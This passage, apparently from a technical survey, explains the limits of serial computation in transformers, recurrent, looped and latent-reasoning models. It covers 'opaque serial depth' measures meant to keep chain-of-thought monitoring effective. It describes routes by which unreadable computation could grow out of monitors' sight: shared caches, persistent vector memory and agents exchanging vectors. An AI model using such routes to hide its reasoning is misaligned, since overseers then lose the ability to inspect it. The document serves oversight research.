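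A designer could allow more loops. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, cite a proof that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations. With polynomially many loops, it can therefore solve every problem in P without writing intermediate tokens. But it loses its speed advantage, because it runs one loop for each token it would otherwise have written.

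### Recurrent layers that cannot follow a shuffle

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba seem to offer serial steps for free. Each layer has a state *h* that it updates at every token:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at token *i*, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Every state depends on the one before, so a thousand tokens seem to give a thousand serial steps. But as Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024, substituting the formula into itself turns the state into one large sum:

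$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

A circuit can compute all the terms at once, so the number of rounds it needs depends only on the long products of matrices. In S4 the matrix *A* is the same at every token, so each product is a power of *A*, and computing powers of a matrix of fixed size is in TC0. In Mamba the matrices vary but are diagonal, so each entry of the state is just multiplied by a number at each token. Multiplying a long list of numbers is also in TC0.

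Changing the order of a series of shuffles can change the result, unlike changing the order in which numbers are multiplied. To follow the ball in the cup game, a layer could store the ball's position as a vector with a single 1, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for cup 1. Swapping cups 1 and 3 exchanges the first and third entries, which gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Each swap can be represented by a matrix, but never a diagonal one, because a diagonal matrix can't move a value from one entry to another.

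Merrill and colleagues built a variant of S4 whose matrices can take any form and depend on the token. One layer can track five objects through a list of any length. Another solution is to apply a nonlinear function to the state at every update, as older recurrent networks do.

In experiments, one-layer versions of both designs learned to compose shuffles at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer, both for this problem and for a second one that is known to be in TC0. Perhaps no weights let these designs solve the second problem at a fixed depth, or perhaps such weights exist but training doesn't find them.

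Newer designs use matrices that mix entries but are still cheap to multiply. DeltaNet's matrix is

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t^{\top} k_t$$

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing, $k_t$ is a row vector and $\beta_t$ is a number. If $\beta_t$ is 2 and $k_t$ has 1/√2 in the first entry, −1/√2 in the third and zeros elsewhere, this is exactly the swap of cups 1 and 3. The range of $\beta_t$ matters a great deal: at fixed precision, a DeltaNet that keeps it below 1 can't even compute parity.

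Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) determined the limits of what these designs can compute in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*. DeltaNet and a similar model, RWKV-7, can solve the hardest problems in PNC1, a class between NC1 and L. PNC1 is defined by circuits of logarithmic depth that add and multiply whole numbers, then check whether the result is positive. Recurrent networks with nonlinear updates can solve problems that are complete for L, even with logarithmic precision.

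In one of the same paper's tests, trained models had to follow links through a graph whose points appeared in order. All the models did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the sizes they were trained on, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on graphs of up to 300 points. When the models had to multiply a long list of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also did well, but the transformer and Mamba did not.

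A recurrent layer can supply serial steps but has weak recall, a tradeoff that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also describes. Transformers, by contrast, can look up any earlier token, but the layers left after the lookup can do little computation on the result.

### Reasoning in vectors

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is one of two designs that established the idea of latent reasoning in language models. The model uses the vector from its last layer as the next input, in place of a token. Xu and Sato point out that one vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once, while each step of a written chain can follow only one.

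The other is Huginn, a looped transformer described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. The user can choose how many times its central block runs. More loops gave better results, especially in mathematics and programming, and the model needed no special training examples with worked steps.

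Later looped models use few loops. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model, found two loops to be the best compromise, because more loops helped very little and made training much slower. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times. (A later section examines reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also loops.) Two or three loops are still a constant number, so a single forward pass stays within TC0, just as it would with a fixed number of extra layers. The theorems show greater computational power only when the number of loops grows with the input.

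### Feeding deep vectors to the next token

In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, published a design that returns the last layer's vector to layer 1 but still writes ordinary text. The next input is

$$u_t = \left(W^H h_{t-1}\right) \odot \sigma\left(W^G e_t\right)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the last layer's vector at the previous position, $e_t$ is the vector for the token just chosen, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. So the old vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. The extra work is less than 1% of a forward pass.

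Wang and colleagues stress that this doesn't make generation deeper. With *L* layers, generating *T* tokens allows a chain of about *T* × *L* steps in either design. But in an ordinary transformer, a result can return from the last layer to the first only through a token of about 17 bits. In this design, it returns as a vector with thousands of entries, so a long computation no longer has to pass through text.

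Writing a thousand meaningless dots gives an ordinary transformer no extra serial steps. A full-bandwidth transformer could, in principle, update the order of five objects in its vector at each dot and give the right answer at the end. But the feedback operates only during generation. The model reads its prompt in one or two parallel passes, so until it starts to write, a long list of swaps in the prompt is as hard to track as before.

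The measured gains are moderate. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens, then trained them further to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) they solved.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 400 billion | 68.4 |
| Ordinary transformer | 1 trillion | 70.1 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 400 billion | 68.1 |
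| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 400 billion | 70.7 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on and prompt read twice | 400 billion | 73.1 |

The full-bandwidth model in the table used 1.5 times as much training compute as an ordinary one on the same tokens. The ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens still scored slightly higher on HumanEval, a programming test. Before instruction training, models with feedback often wrote shorter reasoning, as expected if some of the computation had moved into the vectors. The effect was weaker after instruction training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples, which contained fully written reasoning, taught the models to write everything out again.

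Another experiment suggests that these models don't yet use the vectors for long hidden computations. Wang and colleagues took four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging about 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal state from the text alone. After three parallel passes, the reconstructed state led to the same next token as the original at 99.88% of positions. A network three times as deep could therefore make nearly all the same choices given the text, which would be surprising if the vectors had carried a computation hundreds of steps long. However, four solutions are a small sample, and a model trained with more feedback could behave differently.

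In November, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) published Attention Latent Feedback, which gives the next token access to more than the last layer. The last layer specializes in predicting the next token, and when they fed back different layers one at a time, a layer somewhat below the top worked best. In their design, each sublayer *l* (the attention or feed-forward part of a layer) therefore receives a mixture:

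$$(1-\rho_l)\,x_l + \rho_l\, c_l \left(\beta_l M_l v_l + \beta_{l+1} M_{l+1} v_{l+1} + \cdots + \beta_N M_N v_N\right)$$

The first term is the usual input from the sublayers below. In the second, $v_i$ is the output of sublayer *i* at the previous token, $M_i$ is a learned matrix that adapts it, and *N* is the top sublayer. The weights β add up to 1 and depend on the content. The factor *c* brings both terms to the same scale, and the learned share ρ determines how much feedback is added. The sum starts at *l* because the model can already reach shallower results through ordinary attention.

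In models with 1.6 to 4 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by a little over 2%. The largest model's average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for the full-bandwidth design. Generating a token took only about 1% more computation, but training took 25% more. Xiong and colleagues say that using that extra training computation on a larger ordinary model would give the same benefit. Feedback is therefore most attractive when training data is scarce or the model has to stay small.

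### What vectors and words each do better

Xu and Sato compare written and latent reasoning by representing a computation as a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses the result of another. A chain of thought computes one node per token, so the number of tokens it needs is proportional to the number of nodes. Looped transformers and Coconut can compute all nodes at the same depth at once, so the number of iterations they need is proportional to the graph's depth.

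For example, combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 operations but only ten levels. A chain of thought that works this way writes out 1,023 intermediate results, while a latent model needs about ten iterations. If every operation depends on the one before, there are as many levels as operations, and latent reasoning saves no steps.

Latent models of polynomial width with (log *n*)^*k* iterations solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*. A chain of thought of the same length can solve only problems in TC^(*k*−1), because a constant-depth circuit can simulate each stretch of log *n* tokens by trying every possible sequence. If these two classes differ, latent reasoning can solve more problems than chain of thought in the same number of steps.

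This comparison counts iterations, not total work. A looped transformer recomputes the vectors at every position in each iteration, while a written chain reuses its KV cache and processes one new token at a time. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, because parallel hardware spends much of the time for each token fetching the cache, which leaves computing power unused. Their latent models also have to get wider as the graph grows, and the model can differ for each input length.

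Written reasoning has an advantage in problems that call for random choices. One example is counting the ways to color a map so that no two neighboring countries have the same color. An exact count is generally infeasible, but for some problems of this kind, random sampling gives a reliable estimate in polynomial time. A language model makes random choices whenever it samples a token, so it can do this sampling in a chain of thought. Xu and Sato prove, under standard assumptions, that a chain of thought can produce estimates and samples that deterministic latent reasoning can't. The advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words, so the result doesn't apply to a latent model with a source of random numbers.

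### Why most models still use ordinary transformers

During training, an ordinary transformer can process every position at once, because the complete text is available from the start and each layer uses only results from the layer below. Generating a chain of thought takes one pass per token, but once the text exists, the model can process all of it in a single pass. The written tokens divide the long computation into short pieces that the hardware can process in parallel.

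A hidden vector doesn't appear in the text, so a model that depends on it must compute the vector at position 1, then the one at position 2, and so on. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues measure this sequential computation by the depth of the circuit that processes a known text. They use gates with a limited number of inputs because these are closer to real hardware. With such gates, even a problem in TC0 takes logarithmic depth.

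| Design | Upper limit with a fixed number of layers | Relative depth for 64,000 to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | TC0 | 16 to 20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | About 3 times as much |
| Recurrent network with nonlinear updates | L | 256 to 400 |

The depths leave out constant factors, and all the limits assume logarithmic precision except the one for DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which holds even at higher precision. The last row also depends on the open question of whether L has shallower circuits. Still, the table shows why newer recurrent designs use linear updates. These let a model track shuffles with little loss of training speed, while nonlinear updates would add more power but slow training much more.

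Feedback designs avoid the problem by approximation. Training starts with an ordinary pass over the text, which processes all positions at once. A second pass, also over all positions at once, gives each position the vector that the first pass computed for the position before it. After *k* passes, information has traveled at most *k* − 1 tokens through the feedback path. Wang and colleagues compared training schedules on a model trained on 200 billion tokens. With 75% single passes and 25% double passes, the model's vectors became unstable when the feedback ran longer than in training. When triple passes made up 3% of the training, the model stayed stable far beyond that point, but the researchers don't know why three passes are enough. The model in the table of GSM8K results used triple passes for a quarter of its training.

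With only three passes, training can reward a model for passing useful information two tokens ahead, but it does not directly train the model to maintain a hidden computation over hundreds of tokens. Training on complete runs would do so, but would require processing one position at a time. The Feedback Transformer, a 2020 design, was trained sequentially, which according to Wang and colleagues limited how far it could scale.

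### Steps and storage without text

None of the theorems requires intermediate results to be readable. The limits on a single pass depend on the number of serial steps, and the limits on memory depend on the number of different configurations a system can have. A one-layer recurrent network can track five objects through a list of any length without writing anything, and a looped transformer can match any deterministic chain of thought. If the state gets too large for the network, the system has to store it externally, but a file of vectors would work as well as a file of sentences.

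Text has practical advantages. It makes parallel training possible, and people have already written a great deal of it for models to learn from. Choosing a token also removes small numerical errors, which can build up when a model feeds its own vectors back for hundreds of steps. These advantages could shrink as training methods improve.

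## How can unwritten serial computation be measured?

Looped transformers, recurrent networks and models that feed back their own vectors can all do serial work without writing it down, but in very different amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else being equal. To follow this advice, a developer has to know how much serial work a design can do without text, preferably before paying to train it.

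*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures unwritten serial computation by counting gates in a circuit rather than layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. Normalization might be its own layer or part of another, and an attention layer does more steps in a row than a single matrix multiplication.

### Counting gates between readable points

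Their circuits have wires that carry numbers, all with the same fixed precision. They allow two kinds of gate:

- A gate can combine two numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger or smaller one, or another operation for which the grouping doesn't matter.
- A gate can apply a function to one number, such as an exponential or a square root, if the function consists of smooth (analytic) pieces.

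Each gate has at most two inputs, so adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, whereas a TC0 circuit needs only a constant number. By this measure, even an ordinary transformer gets slightly deeper as its text gets longer.

The depth of a network with *S* parameters is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has a size at most polynomial in *S*:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size poly}(S)}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

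Taking the minimum means the result doesn't depend on how a programmer wrote the network. The size limit rules out circuits that list the right answer for every possible input.

To cover a whole answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join one copy of the network per token into a single large circuit, then mark some of its nodes as readable. The prompt and the final output always count as readable, and in an ordinary transformer so does every token of the chain of thought. For each readable node *u*, let $f^u$ be the function that computes it from the nearest readable nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is then

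$$\max_{u}\ \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

Unwritten serial computation can be measured by the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. For an ordinary transformer, this length equals the depth of one forward pass on the longest text, however many tokens the model writes.

### A small network with depth 9

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts at each readable node and works backward. It adds the depth of each operation to the depth of its deepest input, and stops when it reaches another readable node.

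The demonstration uses a network with one input number, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden units then replace negative results with zero.

| Stage | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

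The total depth is 9. The first hidden layer needs no addition because there is only one input, while later units add four products in two rounds. Doubling the width to eight units would raise the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more round. If people could read the outputs of the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable chain would be 6 steps instead of 9.

### The depth of the Gemma 3 models

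Brown-Cohen and colleagues then calculated bounds by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, counting only tokens as readable. *T* is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
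| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Text length adds little depth because most layers attend only to nearby tokens. In the 1B model, only four layers attend to the whole text, and each gets two steps deeper when the text length doubles.

The other 22 layers of that model have a depth of 169 each. Attention accounts for 71 of these steps, the feed-forward part for 28, four normalizations for 68, and two additions for 2. Normalization only rescales vectors but contributes almost as many steps as attention, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning.

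Such a calculation can take several hours by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a calculator that finishes in seconds and needs only an architecture's program code, not a trained model. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones. For the 1B model, it gives 5,728. The bounds are higher partly because the calculator counts adding a constant to a sum as a separate step, although a circuit can include the constant in the sum.

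### How depth grows in other designs

For larger models and other designs, growth formulas are more useful than exact counts. The formulas in this table come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and leave out constant factors. *L* is the number of layers (60 in the example), *D* the number of entries in each vector (4,096), *T* the number of tokens (131,072) and *K* the number of latent reasoning steps (1,000).

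| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought, vectors unreadable | *KL*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1.7 million |
| Persistent memory of unreadable vectors | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | – |

In a recurrent network, each step of a hidden chain goes either up to the next layer or across to the next token, so a chain can have up to *L* + *T* steps. A latent chain of thought returns to the first layer after every pass, so the maximum number of steps is the depth of one pass times the number of passes.

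Opaque serial depth has no limit when an agent keeps vectors in persistent memory, because the model can read a stored vector, work on it, and write the result back to continue from in the next conversation. Counting every write would give a bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. If the memory contains readable text instead, it adds nothing to the opaque serial depth, so two agents with equally large external memories can have very different depths.

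### A rule that applies before training

All these figures depend on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Testers can check whether someone who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning. They can also consider what training rewarded, since a node trained mainly to imitate human writing probably means what it appears to mean. Both methods involve some judgment, and the first requires a trained model.

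Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a stricter rule. A node counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training, so developers have not added new symbols or free vectors. Markers with a set meaning, such as "end of text", are allowed.
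- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other kind of data.

Training also must not pass gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through the node. The resulting measure is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

The condition about other kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn a model's vectors into long passages of text and another to turn it back into vectors, so that the model's reasoning would look like text. But if the text preserved nearly all the numbers in the vectors, the system would work just like one that feeds its vectors back directly, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque.

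Developers can work out NLS depth before training a model, from its architecture, training plan and intended settings for use, so the measure can inform the decision to train it. This matters because Redwood Research, where most of the paper's contributors work, wants AI companies to publish policies on designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. It proposes opaque serial depth as the baseline measure.

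The tradeoff is that NLS depth does not reflect most of what training does to the text. It stays the same if reinforcement learning gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish, if developers penalize certain content in the chain, or if they train the model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because legibility is harder to define and nobody can predict it before training.

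The two definitions sometimes give very different depths. Some experimental models replace each written token with a blend of several token vectors, weighted by probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blends as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because the blends acquired no meaning in pretraining. For a chain of 1,000 blends, the definition from Sheffield and colleagues gives a depth about a thousand times as large.

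NLS depth also allows more powerful gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. One gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. The circuit can do much of the normalization alongside the next matrix multiplication. With these changes, the calculated depth of Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Because depth depends on how it is calculated, a company with a secret architecture should report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend, with both calculated the same way.

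Among the open-weight models studied, none with a written chain of thought had an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If that trend and the growth in training compute continue, depth will double only every three to four years. Latent reasoning would increase depth far more, since 1,000 steps of it make a model 1,000 times as deep. Mamba increases depth only moderately, because a circuit can compute its updates in parallel.

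### DiffusionGemma under both definitions

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the measurement depends on which nodes count as readable. It is a text diffusion model, which writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of text. It starts each block with 256 random tokens and can change any of them at each of up to 48 steps. It then appends the finished block to the prompt and starts the next one.

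Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model just gave them, so it can contain several candidates at once. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic calculator to compare DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma model it is based on.

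| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

To find out which row applies, Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors. They kept only the token probabilities above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so the model doesn't seem to need the removed information for such tasks. They then looked at the tokens that remained in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position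 or within ten positions of it. Most of what the model passes on is therefore a guess at the text it is about to write.

There were exceptions. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers and write "Gold" instead of a 3 in the units place. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. The finished text therefore omitted a digit that the calculation depended on.

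Even when a model's intermediate states are readable, they may not explain how it got from one to the next. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to put the answer before the reasoning, DiffusionGemma first wrote 9 and changed it to 8 a few steps later. The reasoning it had filled in by then explains the change, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in general a reader might see one answer replace another without learning why.

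Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth because it passes on continuous vectors. A diffusion model that passed on only tokens would be classified as having low NLS depth. They think work on reading the vectors is worthwhile, but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow.

The two assessments are compatible because NLS depth describes what the design allows, while Engels and colleagues measured what one trained model does. They warn that the same vectors could become much less readable after, for example, a lot of reinforcement learning. So it makes sense to treat the factor of 28.6 as a reason to test each new model of this kind, and their results as evidence only about the model they tested.

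### How sharing a cache can make a looped model deeper

A looped transformer's depth normally depends on its number of loops. *LoopKV* (2026) explains that in each loop, a token reads the keys and values that earlier tokens computed in the same loop. Information can therefore move to later tokens or up to the next loop, but never back to an earlier loop. A model that runs eight loops has no hidden chain longer than eight loops, however long the text is.

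This changes if loops share a cache, which developers have a practical reason to do. A model that runs 24 layers four times has to store as many keys and values as a 96-layer model, according to *Looped Latent Attention* (2026). To save memory, Geiping and colleagues gave their looped model Huginn a fixed number of cache slots per token, which later loops overwrite. Suppose there are eight loops and four slots:

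1. At token 1, loop 5 writes its keys and values into slot 1, replacing those from loop 1.
2. At token 2, loop 1 reads slot 1 and finds a result that took token 1 four loops to compute.
3. Token 2 works on this result for four more loops, and its loop 5 writes the outcome into its own slot 1.
4. At token 3, loop 1 continues from there.

Each token adds four loops to the chain. After 1,000 tokens, the chain can be about 4,000 loops long, although no token gets more than eight loops. No part of the chain has to pass through the text, which could be meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues note that with this kind of sharing, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This growth normally happens only while the model is writing, because when it reads a prompt in parallel, all tokens go through the same loop at the same time.

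Letting easy tokens stop early can have the same effect. A later token may then need keys and values that an earlier token never computed. Geiping and colleagues solve this by having the later token read the deepest keys and values available, so an early loop can receive a result from a much later loop.

It is less clear whether trained models would use such a path. With four slots, Huginn did no worse on a conversation test, though it wasn't trained for sharing, but that test doesn't show whether a model carries out long hidden calculations. Other looped models perform worse with sharing. In *Looped Latent Attention*, a model that reused the last loop's cache everywhere no longer solved any of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. *LoopKV* reports significantly lower scores on several tests.

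Training can remove most of this loss. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) describes small models that run four blocks three times, with every looped block reading the earlier tokens' cache from the last one. Each new token can therefore add about eleven block applications to a hidden chain. In the largest model, with 136 million parameters, sharing reduced the caches from fifteen to four and raised the prediction loss only from 3.188 to 3.195. During training, however, the deep results came from a separate parallel pass with ordinary attention, so this method has the same weakness as training feedback designs with a few passes.

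Models can also save memory without sending information back down from later loops to earlier ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026) let later loops read the first loop's cache and a short window of their own. Information still moves only upward, so the number of loops limits the depth as before. In a model with a billion parameters and five loops, this lowered perplexity from 11.39 to 10.32 and cut the memory for keys and values by almost four fifths. At least in models of this size, developers can therefore shrink the cache without accepting greater hidden depth.

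The number of loops per token is therefore not enough to determine a looped model's depth. A company also has to disclose which loops share a cache and whether its figure covers one token or a whole answer. The same applies to OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra's depth, which a later section examines.

### What a depth figure leaves open

Every figure in this section is an upper bound. A low bound is strong evidence that a model can't do much hidden serial work, provided that the nodes marked as readable are in fact readable. A high bound may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit. For example, the calculator gives a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter one. The smaller model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks. Its software sorts the tokens by expert to process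 them in batches and then restores their order. Engels and colleagues explain that the calculator counts this sorting even though it adds no real serial depth.

Even steps that really are serial may not resemble reasoning. In every layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, runs two repeated normalizations that each add about 100 to its NLS depth, for a total of about 12,200 over 61 layers. Each normalization handles only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned weights, so it can't carry out a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest weighting each path by the amount of computation along it.

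Depth also doesn't measure what a model has learned to do. The full-bandwidth transformer, for example, can in principle run a hidden chain through its whole answer, but the trained models don't seem to do this. And a model with low depth can still do harm that takes little planning.

Depth also doesn't measure how much hidden work happens in parallel. If a thousand agents exchanged vectors instead of text, the longest chain might grow only a little while the total unreadable computation grew a thousandfold. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the total computation that a group of models can do without readable text in between.

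Testers can also measure hidden reasoning directly, by giving a trained model problems to solve without writing any steps. These tests come closer to measuring what monitors need to know, but the results depend on how testers prompt or train the model. Light prompting may miss abilities the model has, and heavy training on similar problems may give it new ones.

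## Do the theoretical limits show up in trained models?

If a forward pass can do only a limited number of steps in a row, a model that has to answer immediately should do worst on problems with long chains of dependent steps, and written reasoning should help most on those problems. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this prediction on three open-weight models from 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen-2.5-32B (64 layers). None of them reasons in a hidden phase before answering, so a tester can prevent written reasoning by limiting the length of the answer.

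Kurtulush gave the models 800 questions from each of four standard tests and all 164 from a fifth, HumanEval. The models could use at most 32 tokens to answer directly (64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval) and 2,048 to answer with a chain of thought. Before collecting most of the data, Kurtulush assigned each test to a complexity class and publicly registered the predictions.

| Test | Assigned class | Qwen-32B, direct (%) | Qwen-32B, with CoT (%) | Change across the three models (points) |
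|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics | P-complete | 39.9 | 93.8 | +54 to +68 |
| MATH: competition mathematics | P-complete | 31.9 | 87.3 | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval: short Python functions | L | 62.2 | 85.4 | −29 to +23 |
| MMLU: multiple choice in 57 subjects | TC0 | 82.0 | 84.4 | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge: science questions | TC0 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 0 to +3 |

Writing helped enormously in mathematics and hardly at all on the multiple-choice tests. Kurtulush had also predicted that unnecessary tokens would add noise and lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but scores didn't fall.

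The only significant loss was on HumanEval, where Qwen-7B fell from 74.4% to 45.7% when it reasoned first. Kurtulush doesn't explain the drop. The comparison isn't clean, because a "direct" answer could contain 256 tokens of code, which a model can reread like any other text. The 7B model also outscored the much larger 32B model when answering directly, so something other than reasoning ability probably affected the scores.

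### Do the tests belong to those classes?

A complexity class describes a problem with inputs of every length, but a GSM8K question takes only two to eight steps. Addition, multiplication and division are all in TC0, and so is any fixed number of them in a row, so no theorem prevents a fixed-depth transformer from doing the arithmetic in every GSM8K question directly. Even without a limit on length, it would be too strong to call evaluating arithmetic expressions P-complete, because a program can do it with logarithmic memory, which makes the problem P-complete only if L = P.

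The other labels are also doubtful. Kurtulush matched each test to one abstract problem, such as parity for ARC-Challenge and following a chain of references for HumanEval. As a check, another language model, Gemma 2 27B, classified up to 200 questions from each test. Its labels matched Kurtulush's on 96% of the GSM8K questions, but on only 4.3% of those from HumanEval and 1.5% of those from ARC-Challenge. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.293, below the target of 0.7.

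Kurtulush replies that the predictions depend on the complexity class, not the specific problem. This is a fair defense for ARC-Challenge, because the model judge mostly chose another problem in TC0. It works less well for HumanEval, which the judge mostly grouped with the mathematics tests. Kurtulush also gave HumanEval the same depth score as those tests when correlating depth with the benefit of writing (ρ = 0.66 over 15 pairs of model and test). The correlation therefore compares only two groups, the multiple-choice tests and the rest.

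Sprague and colleagues (2025) had already found that writing out reasoning steps helps mainly with mathematics, in a review of more than 100 papers that Kurtulush cites. They also traced 95% of the gain on MMLU to items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

### More steps within the same test

Comparing easy and hard questions from the same test avoids the problem of labels. The solutions to GSM8K questions mark each use of a calculator, so Kurtulush could sort the questions by the number of calculations. These are the results for Qwen-32B:

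| Calculations | Questions | Direct (%) | With CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

On MATH, sorted by the number of equations, direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4%, while accuracy with a chain of thought fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. The longer questions were therefore not much harder to understand. They were harder to answer without writing. (Kurtulush reports the same pattern for HumanEval, but the direct scores in that breakdown average about 16%, whereas the overall score for the same model is 62.2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong.)

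This is the study's best evidence, but it doesn't show that serial depth is the cause, because counting calculations measures total work, not how much of it must be done in sequence. For example, finding the cost of seven products, each in a different quantity, takes seven multiplications. None depends on another, so a network could do them all in the same layers. A written answer also uses more computation overall than a direct one, and Kurtulush says the experiment can't separate the effect of this extra computation from that of writing down intermediate results. A better test would keep the number of calculations fixed and vary only how many depend on earlier ones.

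The models probably didn't run out of layers either. Qwen-32B has 64 layers and still failed almost half of the questions that needed a single calculation. The theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that inspired the study also doesn't apply at these lengths. Kurtulush calculates that, for Qwen-7B, the theorem guarantees a failure only for prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, whereas the test questions had at most a few thousand. The models were most likely limited by what they had learned to do in one pass, which can be far less than the same architecture could do with different weights.

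### Why training can miss a solution that exists

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), explains one way this happens. For example, a safe might have 100 switches and open only when an odd number of a particular ten are on, with nobody knowing which ten. Someone who watches nine of them learns nothing about whether the safe will open, because the tenth can always change the outcome. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten switches, and no choice looks better than another until all ten are right.

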